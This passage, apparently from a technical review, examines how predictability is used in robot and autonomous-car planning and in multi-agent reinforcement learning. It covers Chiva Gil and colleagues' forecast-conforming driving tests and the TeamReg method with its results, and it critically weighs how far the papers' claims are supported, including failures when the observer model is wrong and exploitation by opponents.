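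Chiva Gil and colleagues think the baseline crashed because it drove unlike a person. This put the network in situations absent from its training data, so it wrongly predicted, for instance, that another car would give way. The smaller deviations from the human driver's path fit this account, though they do not measure how accurate the forecasts were.

The other cars in these scenes replay their recorded movements, so they cannot brake or swerve for the simulated car. A live driver might have given way, as the network predicted. The test is therefore harsh on any car that departs from the original driver's path and much easier on one that follows it closely, because everyone else in the recording had already adjusted to that driver. The paper claims that the benefits extend to interactions with human drivers, but the experiment shows only that imitating a typical driver is safer than ignoring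 one in traffic that does not react. Trials with people, like those on legible motion, would be needed to test whether drivers find the car easier to anticipate.

### Teammates that learn to foresee one another

Chiva Gil and colleagues take the forecasting model as given. In earlier work, Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the forecasts and the behaviour together. In their method, TeamReg, each agent's network has extra outputs that predict its teammates' actions from what the agent itself can observe. The agent then maximises

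expected return − λ₁ (its errors about its teammates) − λ₂ (its teammates' errors about it).

The λ₁ term improves the agent's forecasts, and the λ₂ term pushes it to act the way its teammates expect. For continuous actions, the error is the squared difference between the predicted and true actions. Up to constants, this is the surprise of an observer whose forecast is a normal distribution of fixed width.

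TeamReg extends MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent has a deterministic policy, so an agent's observation determines its action, apart from exploration noise during training. Its teammates can still mispredict that action, because they do not see what it sees and have not fully learned its policy. Training therefore has to make the teammates better at predicting the agent and the agent easier to predict.

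In the SPREAD task, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Roy and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They trained each version ten times and reported the spread across runs as standard errors.

| Version | Return on SPREAD |
|---|---|
| MADDPG | 159 ± 6 |
| MADDPG that predicts teammates (λ₂ = 0) | 183 ± 10 |
| Full TeamReg | 216 ± 12 |
| MADDPG with policy masks, no predictability term | 221 ± 11 |

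Rewarding agents for being predictable added 33 points to the gain from predicting others and made their teammates' predictions more accurate. But the last row shows that agents could do as well without this reward. A policy mask switches off part of an agent's network, letting it switch between several sub-policies, which suits a task where agents pick one landmark from a set. Roy and colleagues also found that prediction errors grew again once the agents began to master the task, because the task reward then outweighed the other terms. They suggest that predictability helps mainly by organising exploration early on, while task rewards are still rare.

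The gains did not extend to every task. On BOUNCE, where two agents joined by a spring have to deflect a falling ball towards a target, TeamReg scored 5.8 ± 1.3 and MADDPG 4.0 ± 1.6. The paper reports this as a significant improvement, but the standard errors are too large to establish significance. In a simulated football game, both versions scored close to zero.

### When the forecast is wrong

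Errors in the observer model affect every method in this family. The robot with the mistaken observer failed to reach its goal because it conformed to the observer's wrong forecast. In the second Waymo crossing, raising λ from 75 to 120 brought collisions back in 7 of 30 runs and cut the distance travelled by a third, even though the car stayed closer to the human driver's path on average. The paper's claim that a larger penalty leads to fewer collisions does not hold there.

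A subtler problem arises when the robot's model of the observer differs from the observer's real expectations. Suppose the model predicts that people expect the robot to go right 90% of the time, so the robot always goes right. A person who expects it to go left 90% of the time then receives 3.32 bits of surprise, and the penalty has made the robot less predictable to that person. Among robots, a designer can avoid this by installing the same model in all of them. Chiva Gil and colleagues give the example of a warehouse fleet, and suggest that car manufacturers could agree on a common forecasting model as an industry standard. People don't share such a model, and their expectations can differ as widely as they did for the robot HERB.

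### When the observer is an opponent

An accurate forecast can also harm the agent if whoever holds it has different aims. Designers of patrol robots maximise entropy for this reason, and the same problem can arise for cooperative robots as soon as their interests diverge.

Roy and colleagues found an example in COMPROMISE, the only one of their tasks in which the agents do not share their rewards. A spring ties two agents together, and each is rewarded for reaching its own landmark. The best joint strategy is to visit the landmarks in turn. TeamReg's average return per agent was 8.8 ± 0.9, compared with 18.1 ± 1.1 for MADDPG. Early in training, one agent often became dominant and dragged the other around, which gave high returns until the weaker agent learned to pull towards its own landmark. The dominant agent then had no strategy for sharing, and the average return fell.

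In the search for good settings, every case of severe domination occurred at a high λ₂, the weight on being predictable. The predictability term therefore probably caused the domination, but it doesn't explain the whole shortfall against MADDPG, because agents that only predicted each other, with λ₂ = 0, also did worse, at 12.9 ± 0.9. Neither agent set out to exploit the other, but Roy and colleagues separately warn that an attacker could steer a coordinated agent by taking over one of its teammates or posing as one.

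The planning penalty can be exploited in a similar way on the road. Suppose the shared model predicts that a car will give way at a narrow gap with probability 90%. Going first then adds λ log 9, or about 2.2λ, to the car's penalty relative to giving way, so the car gives way unless the benefit of going first is larger than that. Another driver who knows this can push ahead at little risk. If engineers later retrain the model on such encounters and the probability rises to 99%, the extra penalty grows to about 4.6λ, and the car gives way even more readily. Chiva Gil and colleagues cite research suggesting that manufacturers might adopt exploitative driving strategies if there were no common convention, and they propose the shared model as a remedy. It would work only if other manufacturers' cars were also penalised for breaking the convention, because a car that ignored the penalty could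 use the same model to predict which cars will yield.
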